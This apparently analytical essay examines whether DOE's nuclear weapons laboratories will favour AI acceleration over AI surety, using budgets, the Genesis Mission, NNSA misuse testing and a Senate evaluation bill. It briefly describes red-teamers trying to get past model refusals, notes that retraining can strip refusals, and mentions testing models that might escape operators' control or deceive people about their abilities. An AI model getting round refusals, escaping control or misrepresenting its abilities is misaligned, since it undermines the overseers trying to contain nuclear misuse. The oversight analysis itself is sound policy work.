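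Because so little of the money was new, some scientists suspect that their own budgets are paying for Genesis. Nuclear physicists have made the most specific complaint. Congress gave their field a record $866 million for fiscal year 2026, 5 percent more than the year before, yet researchers learned that DOE expected to cut most of their research budgets by a third. The leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics protested to Congress in *Support for research in nuclear physics*, warning that more than a third of university research groups would lose their funding.

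The physicists suggested two causes. Congress had asked DOE to prioritize running its large research facilities and had provided no dedicated money for Genesis. Stephenson's figures show the effect of that priority, with $481 million of the 2026 nuclear physics budget going to operating the facilities and $210 million to research. The figures don't show how much of the budget, if any, went to Genesis.

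According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. The dispute may depend partly on what counts as diverting. Two of the 26 challenges are about physics, and one of the October awards went to a team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that uses AI in particle physics calculations. From Gil's position, this money still pays for physics, but a physicist whose experiment has no use for AI would see a cut.

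Other evidence suggests a wider decline in research funding. The AAU, an association of universities, reported that a coalition of research organisations had calculated an 8.4 percent fall in funding for the Office of Science's core research over two years. The request for 2027 would cut nuclear physics by another 9 percent and materials and chemistry research by 20 percent. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the White House's senior science adviser said on the day of the pledge that total federal research funding would decline in 2027. Some of these cuts would probably have come without Genesis, but its awards used existing money, so DOE must have forgone other uses of it. The Senate's limit would restrict how much DOE could move next year.

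### How far this supports premise 3

Genesis strongly supports premise 3 for DOE's civilian AI programme. DOE has promised faster work in every challenge, but none has trustworthy AI as its main purpose. The mission also has higher standing than AI safety. It has a presidential order, its own director and the attention of the White House, while AI safety fell from one of four parts of a plan to a condition attached to some weapons projects. The cuts to other research also support the premise, because DOE found money for AI-driven science in a year when many physicists were losing their funding.

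The evidence for the premise is weaker for the weapons laboratories. NNSA's plans combine speed with some testing, and outsiders can't tell from a list of challenges how the money is divided between the two. The premise also involves a comparison between acceleration and AI surety, and Genesis provides little evidence of what other sponsors might pay for surety work.

The competition's awards are also too small to affect a weapons laboratory's survival. If all 13 of the Los Alamos and Sandia projects are first-phase awards, they are worth at most $9.75 million together, or about a tenth of one percent of what the two laboratories received in 2025. The scientists who applied more likely wanted to do the research, or to use the AI models and computers that come with an award. The directors may also have wanted to join a programme that the White House and the Secretary of Energy care about,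 because DOE decides on the laboratories' budgets, which are about a thousand times larger than the awards.

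## Surety work on AI, and what makes laboratories do it

Sponsors also pay DOE's laboratories to test AI, though they seem to pay them much more to use it. "AI surety" can mean three kinds of work, each with a different customer. Assessment checks test the AI that weapons scientists use in their calculations. General AI assurance tests systems that other people rely on, such as AI that helps protect energy networks. Misuse testing checks whether a commercial model could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

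The table lists a programme for each, with the AI funding requested for fiscal year 2027 in the Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The sums are upper limits because they also cover work that uses AI without testing it.

| Work | Programme | Sponsor | Upper limit ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment checks | Verification and validation of weapons simulations | NNSA's weapons account | 161.6 |
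| General AI assurance | AI-FORTS | DOE's energy cybersecurity office | 17.8 |
| Misuse testing | Nuclear Threat Science | NNSA's non-proliferation account | 52.4 |

Assessment checks extend the work that DOE began funding in the 1990s to make sure its weapons simulations are right. If a laboratory trains a neural network on the results of 1,000 simulations, for example, checkers might run 100 new ones and compare the network's predictions with the results. They also need to compare the predictions with experiments and old nuclear tests, because the network learns the simulations' mistakes too. Most of this work concerns accuracy, which is a matter of reliability rather than surety in the narrow sense. It becomes surety work when the checkers ask whether the network could miss a fault that makes a weapon unsafe, or whether someone could tamper with its training data.

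AI-FORTS is the closest of the three to a public service. It pays national laboratories for an AI testbed and for tools to make energy systems more secure. DOE wants it to do more to counter hostile uses of AI. DOE describes AI-FORTS's 2027 funding as slightly lower than in 2025, but the cybersecurity office's AI money would fall by almost half, from $33.5 million to $17.8 million. Little of this work requires a weapons laboratory. PNNL, a civilian DOE laboratory, has outlined a possible testbed for AI in nuclear security, the protection of nuclear sites and materials.

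### How NNSA tests commercial models

Misuse testing depends much more on the weapons laboratories, because few other people know which of a model's answers about nuclear weapons are right. Nuclear Threat Science, a programme that studies improvised bombs and lost or stolen foreign weapons, is responsible for this testing. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* calls it NNSA's lead for understanding how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The programme is developing a framework for assessing how much advances in AI, along with digital security threats, add to an adversary's nuclear capabilities. It covers open and proprietary models.

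In his national security memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, President Biden told DOE to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests of this kind, and to find legal and technical ways to move a company's model into them quickly (White House, 2024). The classified facilities matter because a well-chosen question or a correct answer can reveal a secret.

Testers then run automated evaluations using a set of questions that NNSA updates regularly, while human red-teamers talk to the model and try to get past its refusals. The memorandum also called for testing models both as they come and, where appropriate, after further training that might improve their performance. A model that refuses to discuss weapons may still contain dangerous knowledge, and anyone who can retrain it may be able to remove the refusals.

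The 2027 budget request includes money to study how AI tools combined with open-source software could help an adversary. A model that contains no secret information might still help a bomb-maker if it could run public physics codes and correct its own mistakes.

The testers' hardest task is deciding how much help from a model is too much. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, says it is inherently difficult to determine whether the most advanced models could substantially increase nuclear risks. A chatbot cannot supply the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs, but the forum points out that these materials are safe partly because attackers don't know how particular sites guard them. A thorough test would therefore cover theft as well as bomb design.

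The best-known case involves Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the company and NNSA were testing whether Claude would reveal sensitive nuclear information. A senior NNSA official told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation."

Anthropic and NNSA later built a classifier, a program that scans conversations with Claude and flags those that look like attempts to get help with a weapon. They tested it on hundreds of artificial conversations so that NNSA would not have to disclose secrets and Anthropic would not have to share its users' chats. According to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse*, the classifier caught hostile prompts without blocking legitimate discussion of nuclear policy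 or energy. But those prompts came from Anthropic's own testers, so this is weaker evidence than catching attempts by outsiders would be.

Misuse testing only partly fits premise 4, that AI surety earns less and can slow the work that pays. It does seem to earn less. NNSA wants $152 million more for the counter-terrorism programme that contains Nuclear Threat Science, but most of the stated uses are emergency equipment, training, forensics and buildings. However, a bad test result wouldn't delay any of the laboratories' own work. It would probably bring them more, since someone would have to study the danger and help the company reduce it. A faulty warhead brings them work in the same way under stockpile stewardship.

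### DOE's duty to test, and what became of it

In an executive order of October 2023, Biden told DOE to develop tools for evaluating AI models. His 2024 memorandum made the duty more specific. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary testing for most dangers, but DOE would lead on nuclear risk, acting mainly through NNSA. DOE had 120 days to seek the ability to test models quickly, and 180 days to complete its first evaluations, each within 30 days of receiving a model. After 270 days, and then every year, it had to tell the president what it had found, whether anything needed correcting and whether its methods were good enough.

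The memorandum gave the Department of Energy (DOE) no power to stop a company from releasing a model. All three deadlines also fell after Biden left office. DOE's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* presented the new duties as building on FASST, the department's plan for using AI to speed up science.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office but left the memorandum in place for more than a year. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the old memorandum as outdated and a burden on AI adoption. The new memorandum directs the Secretary of Energy to apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission. Its public text doesn't direct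 DOE to test commercial models for nuclear risk, though a classified annex, due by early September, may do so.

There is no clear sign that NNSA's programme has stopped. The Department of Energy's undated *AI* describes the department as leading the government's tests of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk. The 2027 budget request includes money for experts to evaluate the nuclear "knowledge, capabilities, and implications" of these models, a phrase that also appears in Biden's memorandum. But the department probably wrote the request before Trump replaced that memorandum. The programme therefore appears to have staff and a budget but no published order requiring it, so a future head of NNSA could let it shrink without breaking any public rule.

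Trump gave a related job to other agencies that same week. His executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up voluntary testing of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Companies may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency run the scheme, and the order doesn't mention DOE. It also rules out using the scheme to require licences for new models.

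### The Senate bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would give DOE a much larger role. It would create a programme in DOE to test any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who refused, or who released a system without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day.

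Under the bill, DOE would test whether AI systems could help with weapons, escape their operators' control, deceive people about their abilities or threaten critical infrastructure. Within 360 days, DOE would have to recommend a permanent form of federal oversight. It would also have to develop options, possibly including nationalisation, for managing the development of an AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

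The bill is less strict than its fines suggest because it sets no pass mark. A company complies by taking part in the tests and supplying what DOE asks for, so it could release a system that had done badly. The bill also provides no money, and it names neither NNSA nor the weapons laboratories, so DOE could give much of the work to Argonne or Oak Ridge, which are civilian laboratories with large computers.

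Congress has not acted on it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into websites. The Speaker of the House signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that wider negotiations had stalled.

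Hawley has since turned to a different remedy. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he used a 30 September hearing to promote a planned bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. The evaluation bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

### Peurifoy's campaign for safer weapons

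Sandia's engineers spent about sixteen years trying to get modern safety features into weapons the armed forces already had. Their campaign is a good test of premise 5, that no law, sponsor's requirement or professional culture offsets the pull of money. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) tells the story largely through Bob Peurifoy, who took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973.

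By then Sandia had a separate safety department, where an engineer named Stan Spray burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they failed. He found that ordinary circuit boards, which are supposed to insulate the metal tracks on their surface from one another, can conduct electricity when they char. A fire could therefore connect two circuits that the designers had kept apart, and current might reach the detonators without passing through the switch meant to stop it. In response, Sandia developed the combination of stronglinks and weaklinks in the early 1970s, and the system entered the stockpile in 1977.

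In 1968 the Defense Department had already adopted written limits of one in a billion and one in a million on the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation, but it applied them only to new weapons. Thousands of older weapons stayed in service, some on bombers kept fuelled and ready to take off.

In November 1974 Peurifoy and his colleagues got Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, to write to the Atomic Energy Commission. Fowler warned that many older weapons carried by aircraft did not meet modern safety standards, and wanted the government to refit or retire them. The armed forces studied the problem and restricted some operations, but the Air Force preferred to spend its money on new weapons. Peurifoy kept pressing for these changes as he rose to vice president. In September 1980 a B-52 bomber loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and burned for hours while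 a strong wind blew the flames away from the weapons.

The deadlock ended in 1990, after the press reported on the dangers and the laboratory directors raised their concerns with Congress. In June the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, removed a short-range missile, one of the most worrying weapons, from the bombers on alert. Meanwhile the House Armed Services Committee had asked three physicists to review the safety of the whole stockpile. They were Sidney Drell of Stanford, who led the panel, Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore.

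The Drell panel reported in December 1990 that only about half the weapons in the stockpile had the modern system of stronglinks and weaklinks. It recommended putting the system in all of them. It also wanted every weapon carried by aircraft to have a less sensitive explosive and a pit that could withstand fire.

It is hard to say how much difference the panel made. Cheney had acted before it reported, and the military retired many of the old weapons without refitting them because the Cold War ended. The panel made safety a public priority and gave Congress an authoritative judgement that Sandia's engineers had been right, but it could not make the armed forces pay for every improvement. The Navy still rejected the less sensitive explosive for its submarine missiles, which is why O'Leary heard about the issue again in 1993.

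The engineers, the requirement and the panel each did something the others could not. Peurifoy's group found the fault and built the remedy, but it had no control over the Air Force's budget. The 1968 limits made new weapons safer without a separate dispute over each one, but they did not change the old weapons. Congress would listen to Drell's panel, which didn't have to please the Air Force, but the panel relied on evidence that people inside the laboratories had been collecting for twenty years.

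The campaign is less useful as evidence about premise 4, because refitting thousands of weapons would have brought Sandia a great deal of work. Peurifoy's conscience and his laboratory's interests both favored the campaign, although annoying the Air Force carried a risk. Surety work had also brought Sandia money before. The laboratory looked for other sponsors around 1960, when a pause in nuclear testing threatened it with layoffs and perhaps closure. Drewien and colleagues list better use control among the paid projects it had taken on by 1963. Surety work can evidently help a laboratory survive if a sponsor is willing to pay for the work.

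### Would the safety culture carry over to AI?

Optimists can argue that the laboratories would test AI well without being told to. Sandia trains people to ask how something might fail, and Peurifoy's group kept asking even when its customer wanted it to stop. Red-teaming an AI model is much like burning a circuit board to see what happens. The laboratories are also used to protecting secrets and to designing systems that only authorised people can use.

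The best reply is that this culture failed for fifteen years to get dangerous weapons off the bombers, until outsiders stepped in. Sandia also set up its safety department in about 1968, the year of the numerical limits, so we can't tell how long the culture would have lasted without that requirement. And some of the culture's methods depend on physical properties. Engineers can choose a weaklink that fails at a known temperature, but nobody knows of a comparable property of a language model that would guarantee it fails safely.

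Sceptics think laboratories do surety work only when a customer sets a standard and can refuse delivery. This explains why new weapons got stronglinks after 1968 while old ones did not. It also suggests that the government's power as a buyer matters more than the attitudes of laboratory staff. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, one contributor expected that purchases by governments and companies over the next three years would determine which AI firms operate at scale, and on whose terms.

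Trump's memorandum requires national security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the NSA and the intelligence agencies had until early October to submit standard methods for testing it. NNSA could cite this requirement to refuse a model that fails a check. But the memorandum contains nothing like the one-in-a-million limit, and it also directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". The requirement applies only to AI that agencies adopt, so it would not stop a company from selling a dangerous model to the public.

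Defenders of the laboratories' culture can fairly reply to the sceptics that the customer is sometimes the problem. The Air Force did have the power to refuse delivery, and in effect used it to refuse the safety refits. A customer in a hurry may set a low standard or waive a high one. Somebody also has to know what to ask for, and officials would have had much less reason to demand stronglinks without Spray's burnt circuit boards.

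The sceptics' account fits the record better, but it should add that whoever sets the standard must not be waiting to use the product. For nuclear weapons, senior officials and, belatedly, Congress set the standard. Nobody does so for commercial AI models, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not change that without a pass mark. Premise 5 is therefore strongest for misuse testing and weakest for assessment checks, because NNSA has to answer for the weapons and can reject the laboratories' methods.

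### A model that speeds up assessment and must pass a test

Suppose Livermore trains an AI model to replace a three-week simulation, and the model gives an answer in a minute. Weapons managers can't use it until checkers have shown that it is accurate enough. The model is built to speed up the work, but whether the checking is a real safeguard depends on what happens if the model fails the check.

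The laboratories express confidence in a weapon as the ratio of margin to uncertainty, so any error an AI model adds to the uncertainty lowers that confidence. Suppose a weapon has a margin of 3 and an uncertainty of 1.5 when scientists use the slow simulation, giving a ratio of 2. The checkers find that the AI model adds an error of 0.5 for parts like those in its training data. The uncertainty rises to 2 and the ratio falls to 1.5, which managers might accept in return for the speed. For badly aged parts, unlike any in the training data, the model adds an error of 1.5. The uncertainty then rises to 3 and the ratio falls to 1, so the margin no longer exceeds the uncertainty.

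A sensible manager would use the AI model for the familiar parts and keep the slow simulation for the aged ones. The check would then have changed a decision, so it should count as assurance even though the project also saves time. If managers would have used the model for every part whatever the result, the check was only a formality. Premise 4 is partly right here, because the check slows the work, but without it nobody could defend the faster answer in the yearly assessment.

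If the people checking a model work for the team that built it, they may feel pressure to give a low estimate of its error so that their colleagues can finish on time. Sandia dealt with a similar problem by keeping its safety department separate from its designers.

Delay also carries a safety risk. The Drell panel reported that three-dimensional calculations, which had only recently become possible, showed a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation in some warheads than anyone had believed. An AI model might likewise reveal dangers that slower methods miss. NNSA could gain that speed and still keep the check meaningful by writing down the largest acceptable error before anyone trains the model. It could then ask Los Alamos and Livermore to test each other's models.

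## What the budgets of 2025 to 2027 say about the argument

The latest budget request is evidence against premise 2, that nuclear weapons no longer secure the laboratories' money, staff and independence. The administration asked Congress for $27.4 billion for weapons work in fiscal year 2027, 35 percent more than the regular funding law provided for 2026. The laboratories hardly need AI to survive if their main sponsor expects to grow that fast.

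The real increase is probably smaller, because the 2025 tax and spending law gave NNSA another $3.9 billion on top of its regular funding. NNSA planned to commit most of this money during fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). If the full $3.9 billion is counted as 2026 money, the increase in weapons funding would be 13 percent.

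### Where the new weapons money would go

The table shows the main programmes in the Department of Energy's weapons request, in millions of dollars. The last column treats all the one-off money as 2026 funding.

| Programme | 2026 regular | One-off | 2027 request | Change | Change with one-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production modernisation | 5,327 | 2,507 | 8,786 | +65% | +12% |
| Warhead programmes and upkeep | 5,906 | 400 | 6,458 | +9% | +2% |
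| Buildings and operations | 3,348 | 600 | 4,761 | +42% | +21% |
| Research and engineering | 3,310 | 368 | 4,567 | +38% | +24% |
| Simulation (part of research) | 866 | 115 | 910 | +5% | −7% |
| University programmes | 100 | 0 | 0 | −100% | −100% |
| Whole account | 20,378 | 3,885 | 27,441 | +35% | +13% |

Production modernisation, which pays for the plants and equipment that make weapon parts, accounts for nearly half of the $7.1 billion increase over regular funding. Simulation gets less than 1 percent of the increase. Its funding falls if one-off money is counted, because NNSA put the $115 million that the 2025 law provided for AI into the simulation programme.

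The weapons account also pays for factories in other states, so its growth doesn't show how each laboratory's funding would change. The next table gives regular DOE funding, in millions of dollars, for the two laboratories that design nuclear explosives.

| Source of money | Los Alamos 2026 | Los Alamos 2027 | Livermore 2026 | Livermore 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production modernisation | 1,384 | 2,472 | 166 | 314 |
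| Weapons research and engineering | 892 | 1,060 | 1,207 | 1,363 |
| Simulation (part of research) | 308 | 214 | 238 | 233 |
| Office of Science | 85 | 43 | 51 | 38 |
| All DOE funding | 5,125 | 6,754 | 2,646 | 3,204 |

Los Alamos would gain the most, mainly because it makes pits. Production accounts for 64 percent of the increase in its weapons funding. Simulation funding would fall by 31 percent at Los Alamos and 2 percent at Livermore, although it would rise nationally. NNSA may be holding money elsewhere for a new computer, so the cuts could be temporary.

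The Department of Energy's total funding for Sandia would rise by 24 percent, to just under $4 billion. But a laboratory's funding can fall even when the weapons account grows. In 2026 the account grew by nearly 6 percent, yet the department's funding for Sandia fell by 10 percent and its funding for Livermore by 6 percent. These figures appear to leave out the one-off money, so the laboratories may have lost less.

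### What remains of the survival motive

A defender of premise 2 can reply that budget booms end. The weapons budget grew strongly in the 1980s, and then weapons research lost more than a fifth of its funding in five years. NNSA plans for the account to rise from $27.4 billion in 2027 to $29.7 billion in 2031, about 2 percent a year, which would be no real growth if inflation were 2 percent. A director who hires a young computer scientist in 2027 has to think about budgets well beyond 2031.

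Fear of a future cut is a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't support the premise, because managers can fear a cut in any year, even when the budget is good. The fear is useful for prediction only if it affects what managers do while money is plentiful. For example, they might accept an AI sponsor who pays less than NNSA in return for a longer commitment. Sandia's decision to keep its outside customers while its weapons funding tripled is at least consistent with such an effect.

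A better reply is that the laboratories can't spend production money on research, so Los Alamos can't use funds for pit production to pay someone who writes simulation software. But weapons research as a whole is growing too, by 19 percent at Los Alamos and 13 percent at Livermore. The shortage is mostly in computing, where Livermore's simulation funding in the 2027 request is 22 percent below its 2025 level.

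That matters because the people who write and run weapons simulations are among those best placed to work on AI. The leader of a computing group could have good reason to look for AI money in a year when the laboratory's director has no reason to. Premise 2 therefore looks false for the laboratories as institutions in 2027, but it may be true of the groups that would do much of the AI work. How much this helps the incentive argument depends on who chooses the projects. A director with a growing budget could tell the computing group to test AI models and pay for it, but would do so only if the director thought the testing mattered.

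Staff and standing matter as well as budgets. NNSA proposed ending its university programmes, which support research in fields the laboratories recruit from, and restarting them in 2028 at $26 million, about a quarter of their 2026 level. AI companies also pay better than the laboratories, so interesting AI work might help the laboratories keep people they would otherwise lose.

I find no strong link between this motive and acceleration, though.

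 Testing AI models for dangerous faults may appeal to recruits just as much as using the models to design materials.

### What DOE spends on AI

The Department of Energy adds up its AI funding across all its offices. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Part of DOE | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons work | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |
| Non-proliferation | 47.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
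| Naval reactors | 9.4 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Office of Science | 274.0 | 372.7 | 370.4 |
| New AI and quantum office | – | – | 1,200.0 |
| Other offices | 319.4 | 233.6 | 174.0 |
| Total | 769.0 | 888.9 | 1,969.0 |

AI is a very small part of the weapons budget. The $161.6 million requested for 2027 is about 0.6 percent of the weapons account, down from 1.1 percent in 2026 and almost the same share as in 2025.

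The apparent 26 percent fall in 2027 may be misleading, because DOE doesn't say whether the 2026 figure includes the one-off $115 million for AI. If it does, regular AI funding for weapons work was only about $105 million in 2026, and the request would raise it by 54 percent. If it doesn't, the laboratories had more AI money in 2026 than the table shows, and the fall is steeper than 26 percent. The 2026 figure is $101.5 million higher than the 2025 one, which is close to the one-off sum, so DOE probably included most of it. In that case NNSA is increasing its regular spending on AI, from a low base.

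DOE's total more than doubles only because of the new office. Without it, the 2027 request is $769 million, 13 percent less than in 2026 and almost the same as in 2025. The 2025 total is not fully comparable, because it includes $117.5 million for ARPA-E, DOE's agency for high-risk energy research, and DOE had not yet set figures for ARPA-E's AI spending in later years.

The new office would pay for several AI supercomputers and for the Genesis Mission. DOE's AI table doesn't name the sites, but the most likely are Argonne and Oak Ridge, civilian laboratories where DOE has already announced such machines. The funding listed for those two laboratories would fall by 17 and 16 percent, so DOE has presumably recorded the new office's money elsewhere for now. If the machines go there, most of DOE's new AI money would not go to the weapons laboratories. Weapons work would receive 8 percent of DOE's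 AI funding, down from 25 percent in 2026.

This supports premise 3, that money in AI goes mainly to acceleration, more than the conclusion about the weapons laboratories. The laboratories' managers can see where the money is, but much of it is meant for other organizations.

### What the AI figures leave out

DOE doesn't list AI surety separately, so one can set only rough upper limits on its share of the budget. The three programmes that pay for AI testing in weapons, energy security and non-proliferation belong to budget lines worth $231.8 million in the 2027 request. The Office of Science's computing programme, with $119.5 million for AI, also develops ways to "benchmark, verify, and validate" AI. If no other office does any testing, AI surety is at most 18 percent of the total, or 46 percent if Congress refuses to fund the new office. The true share is probably far below either limit,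 because these lines also pay for much ordinary AI work.

Some surety work may be missing from the AI figures. NNSA has a separate programme to stop anyone from sabotaging weapons or the tools used to design them, and one of its aims is to let the laboratories adopt new technology responsibly. Its funding at Livermore would rise from $17 million to $26 million in 2027. Checking an AI model for tampering would fit the programme, but DOE doesn't say how much of the money is for AI.

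On the other hand, the totals include the cost of commercial AI tools for office work, which is neither research nor surety. They also count all of the new office's funding as AI spending, although the office will work on quantum computing too.

The figures cover only DOE money. They exclude the computing time that companies have promised to the Genesis Mission and AI projects funded by the Defense Department. The Defense Department projects could matter a great deal at Sandia. The figures also don't separately identify AI projects within the research that the laboratories choose for themselves. The laboratories spent $669 million on that research in 2025. If a tenth of that went to AI, it would equal about two-fifths of the AI money requested for weapons work.

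### What Congress has enacted

The 2027 figures are still a request. President Trump signed DOE's most recent full-year appropriations law, for 2026, on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

The House scheduled its debate on DOE's 2027 funding bill for June, and members proposed amendments on data centres and energy prices (Picon, 2026, *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills*). By late July, negotiators were stuck on the full-year bills (Picon, 2026, *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate*). The Senate committee did not release its version of the DOE bill until November.

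On 8 December, three days before DOE's stopgap funding was due to expire, the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announced a plan to fund Congress, military construction and veterans' programmes, but not DOE, for the full year. The House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend DOE's stopgap funding until 19 March 2027, almost halfway through the fiscal year.

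Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, so the laboratories have not yet received the large increase. Congress made exceptions for some NNSA construction projects, including the underground complex in Nevada where the laboratories conduct subcritical experiments. The House amendment would add a Sandia facility for the power sources used in weapons.

The $1.2 billion for the new AI office is also undecided, and Wilkinson reported opposition to it in both chambers. Managers who planned staffing around that money would have taken a considerable risk.

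### What earns the contractor its fee

NNSA's yearly grade gives Livermore's contractor a small financial incentive to expand the use of AI. If the three science and technology objectives for 2026 counted equally, the AI objective would be worth about $2 million, compared with about $24 million for the weapons goal.

No goal rewarded finding a fault in an AI system, so a contractor that delayed an AI project to test it could even lose a little money if NNSA's graders saw only the delay. This supports premises 3 and 4, but the sum, two million dollars, is less than a tenth of one percent of DOE's yearly funding for Livermore.

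The wording may matter more than the money, because managers learn from it what their sponsor wants to hear about at the end of the year. NNSA could cheaply change the wording to ask the contractor which AI systems it tested, what faults it found and what it did about them.

### If weapons funding fell by a third

If Congress approved the 2027 request and later cut weapons funding by a third while keeping AI funding the same, the weapons account would fall to about $18.3 billion, only 5 percent below its 2025 level. But the laboratories would have hired people and started projects based on the larger budget. If each lost a third of its weapons money, together they would lose about $4 billion a year.

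If the incentive argument is right, managers would then compete hard for AI money. They would move programmers from weapons simulations to projects meant to speed up research, and they would stop any AI testing that no sponsor paid for. They might also accept close supervision by the White House or a company, which they would have refused in a better year.

However, AI could not make up for the cut, because DOE's entire AI request for 2027 is less than half of what the laboratories would lose. They would also have to look for other work, as they did after 1988, when radioactive waste brought in more new money than any fashionable technology. The argument would therefore still hold if AI remained a small part of the laboratories' work after such a cut, but it would be in doubt if a laboratory protected its AI testers while laying off people whose projects had sponsors.

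Managers who mainly wanted to preserve weapons skills would instead favour AI projects that kept weapons designers in practice, such as checking simulations against old nuclear tests, even if a general-purpose AI project brought in more money.

### If Congress paid for AI evaluation

If Congress required the weapons laboratories to evaluate the most capable AI models and gave them $500 million a year to do it, about three times the AI money in the 2027 weapons request, AI surety would be well funded and required by law. Premises 3, 4 and 5 would then no longer hold for these laboratories.

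If the incentive argument is right about what managers want, they would welcome the duty, put good people on it and ask for more money the following year. If they did, that account of their motives would look right, but the argument's conclusion that the laboratories' role will be acceleration would be false. If managers instead gave the work to junior staff and kept their best people on acceleration, something other than money would be driving them, perhaps the scientists' own preferences or a belief that the duty would not last.

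How Congress funded the testing would affect its quality. With a fixed yearly budget, the testers would not lose funding if they found nothing wrong. If the budget depended on how many dangers they reported, they would have a reason to exaggerate. They might be too lenient if they relied on AI companies for computing time.

### Whether weapons production will crowd out AI

Both thought experiments assume the laboratories would have people to spare for AI, which may not be true. A rival forecast is that weapons production will take so much money, staff and attention that neither acceleration nor AI surety becomes an important role.

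Congress has set a legal deadline for NNSA to be able to make 80 pits a year, and NNSA aims to reach that capacity as close to 2030 as possible. AI work has no legal deadline, so a manager who has to choose between delaying pits and delaying an AI project will probably delay the AI project. Testing AI for misuse is especially likely to be delayed, because it requires experts who know how nuclear weapons work, and NNSA's seven warhead programmes need them too.

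Members of Congress seem to have similar priorities. The Congressional Research Service summarised the issues that members raised at five hearings in April and May 2026 on NNSA's request. Pit production appears in all five summaries, and AI in none. The summaries are selective, so someone may have asked about AI, but it was evidently not a leading concern.

Large nuclear projects also tend to cost more than planned. In December 2024 DOE raised the estimated cost of a uranium processing plant in Tennessee to $10.35 billion and moved its completion to January 2032. It blamed suppliers, labour shortages and its own optimistic planning, and acknowledged that such overruns use up money needed for other urgent building work. If production at Los Alamos cost 10 percent more than the 2027 request, the extra $247 million would exceed the laboratory's whole simulation budget, and also all the AI money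 in the national weapons request. NNSA could not simply use research money to cover the overrun, because Congress funds these programmes separately, but it could request less for research the next year.

NNSA's plans for later years follow the same pattern. Funding for production modernisation would grow by 12 percent between 2027 and 2031, while the total for weapons research and engineering would stay at about $4.6 billion, a cut after inflation.

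But under the same plans, the simulation budget grows by 13 percent over those years, so NNSA does not intend to hold down computing budgets indefinitely. Production could also increase the demand for AI. NNSA expects some of its AI pilot projects to enter early production use in 2027, and if they save time, production managers will want more of them.

Crowding out therefore seems more likely to affect work on AI surety than work on acceleration. A factory that is behind schedule could use a faster design tool. Its managers don't think they have time to test one, but they would still need some checks before relying on it for a weapon part. They would have much less reason to lend their experts to a programme that tests commercial chatbots.

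Under both the crowding-out forecast and the incentive argument, AI work would grow after a cut in weapons funding, but they differ on which kind. If production had been crowding AI out, the cut would free people for both AI surety and acceleration. Under the incentive argument, acceleration would grow and unfunded testing would shrink. The crowding-out forecast can also be tested while weapons funding remains high. It would be wrong if AI's share of the weapons account rose well above 1 percent while the laboratories were still struggling to meet their production deadlines.
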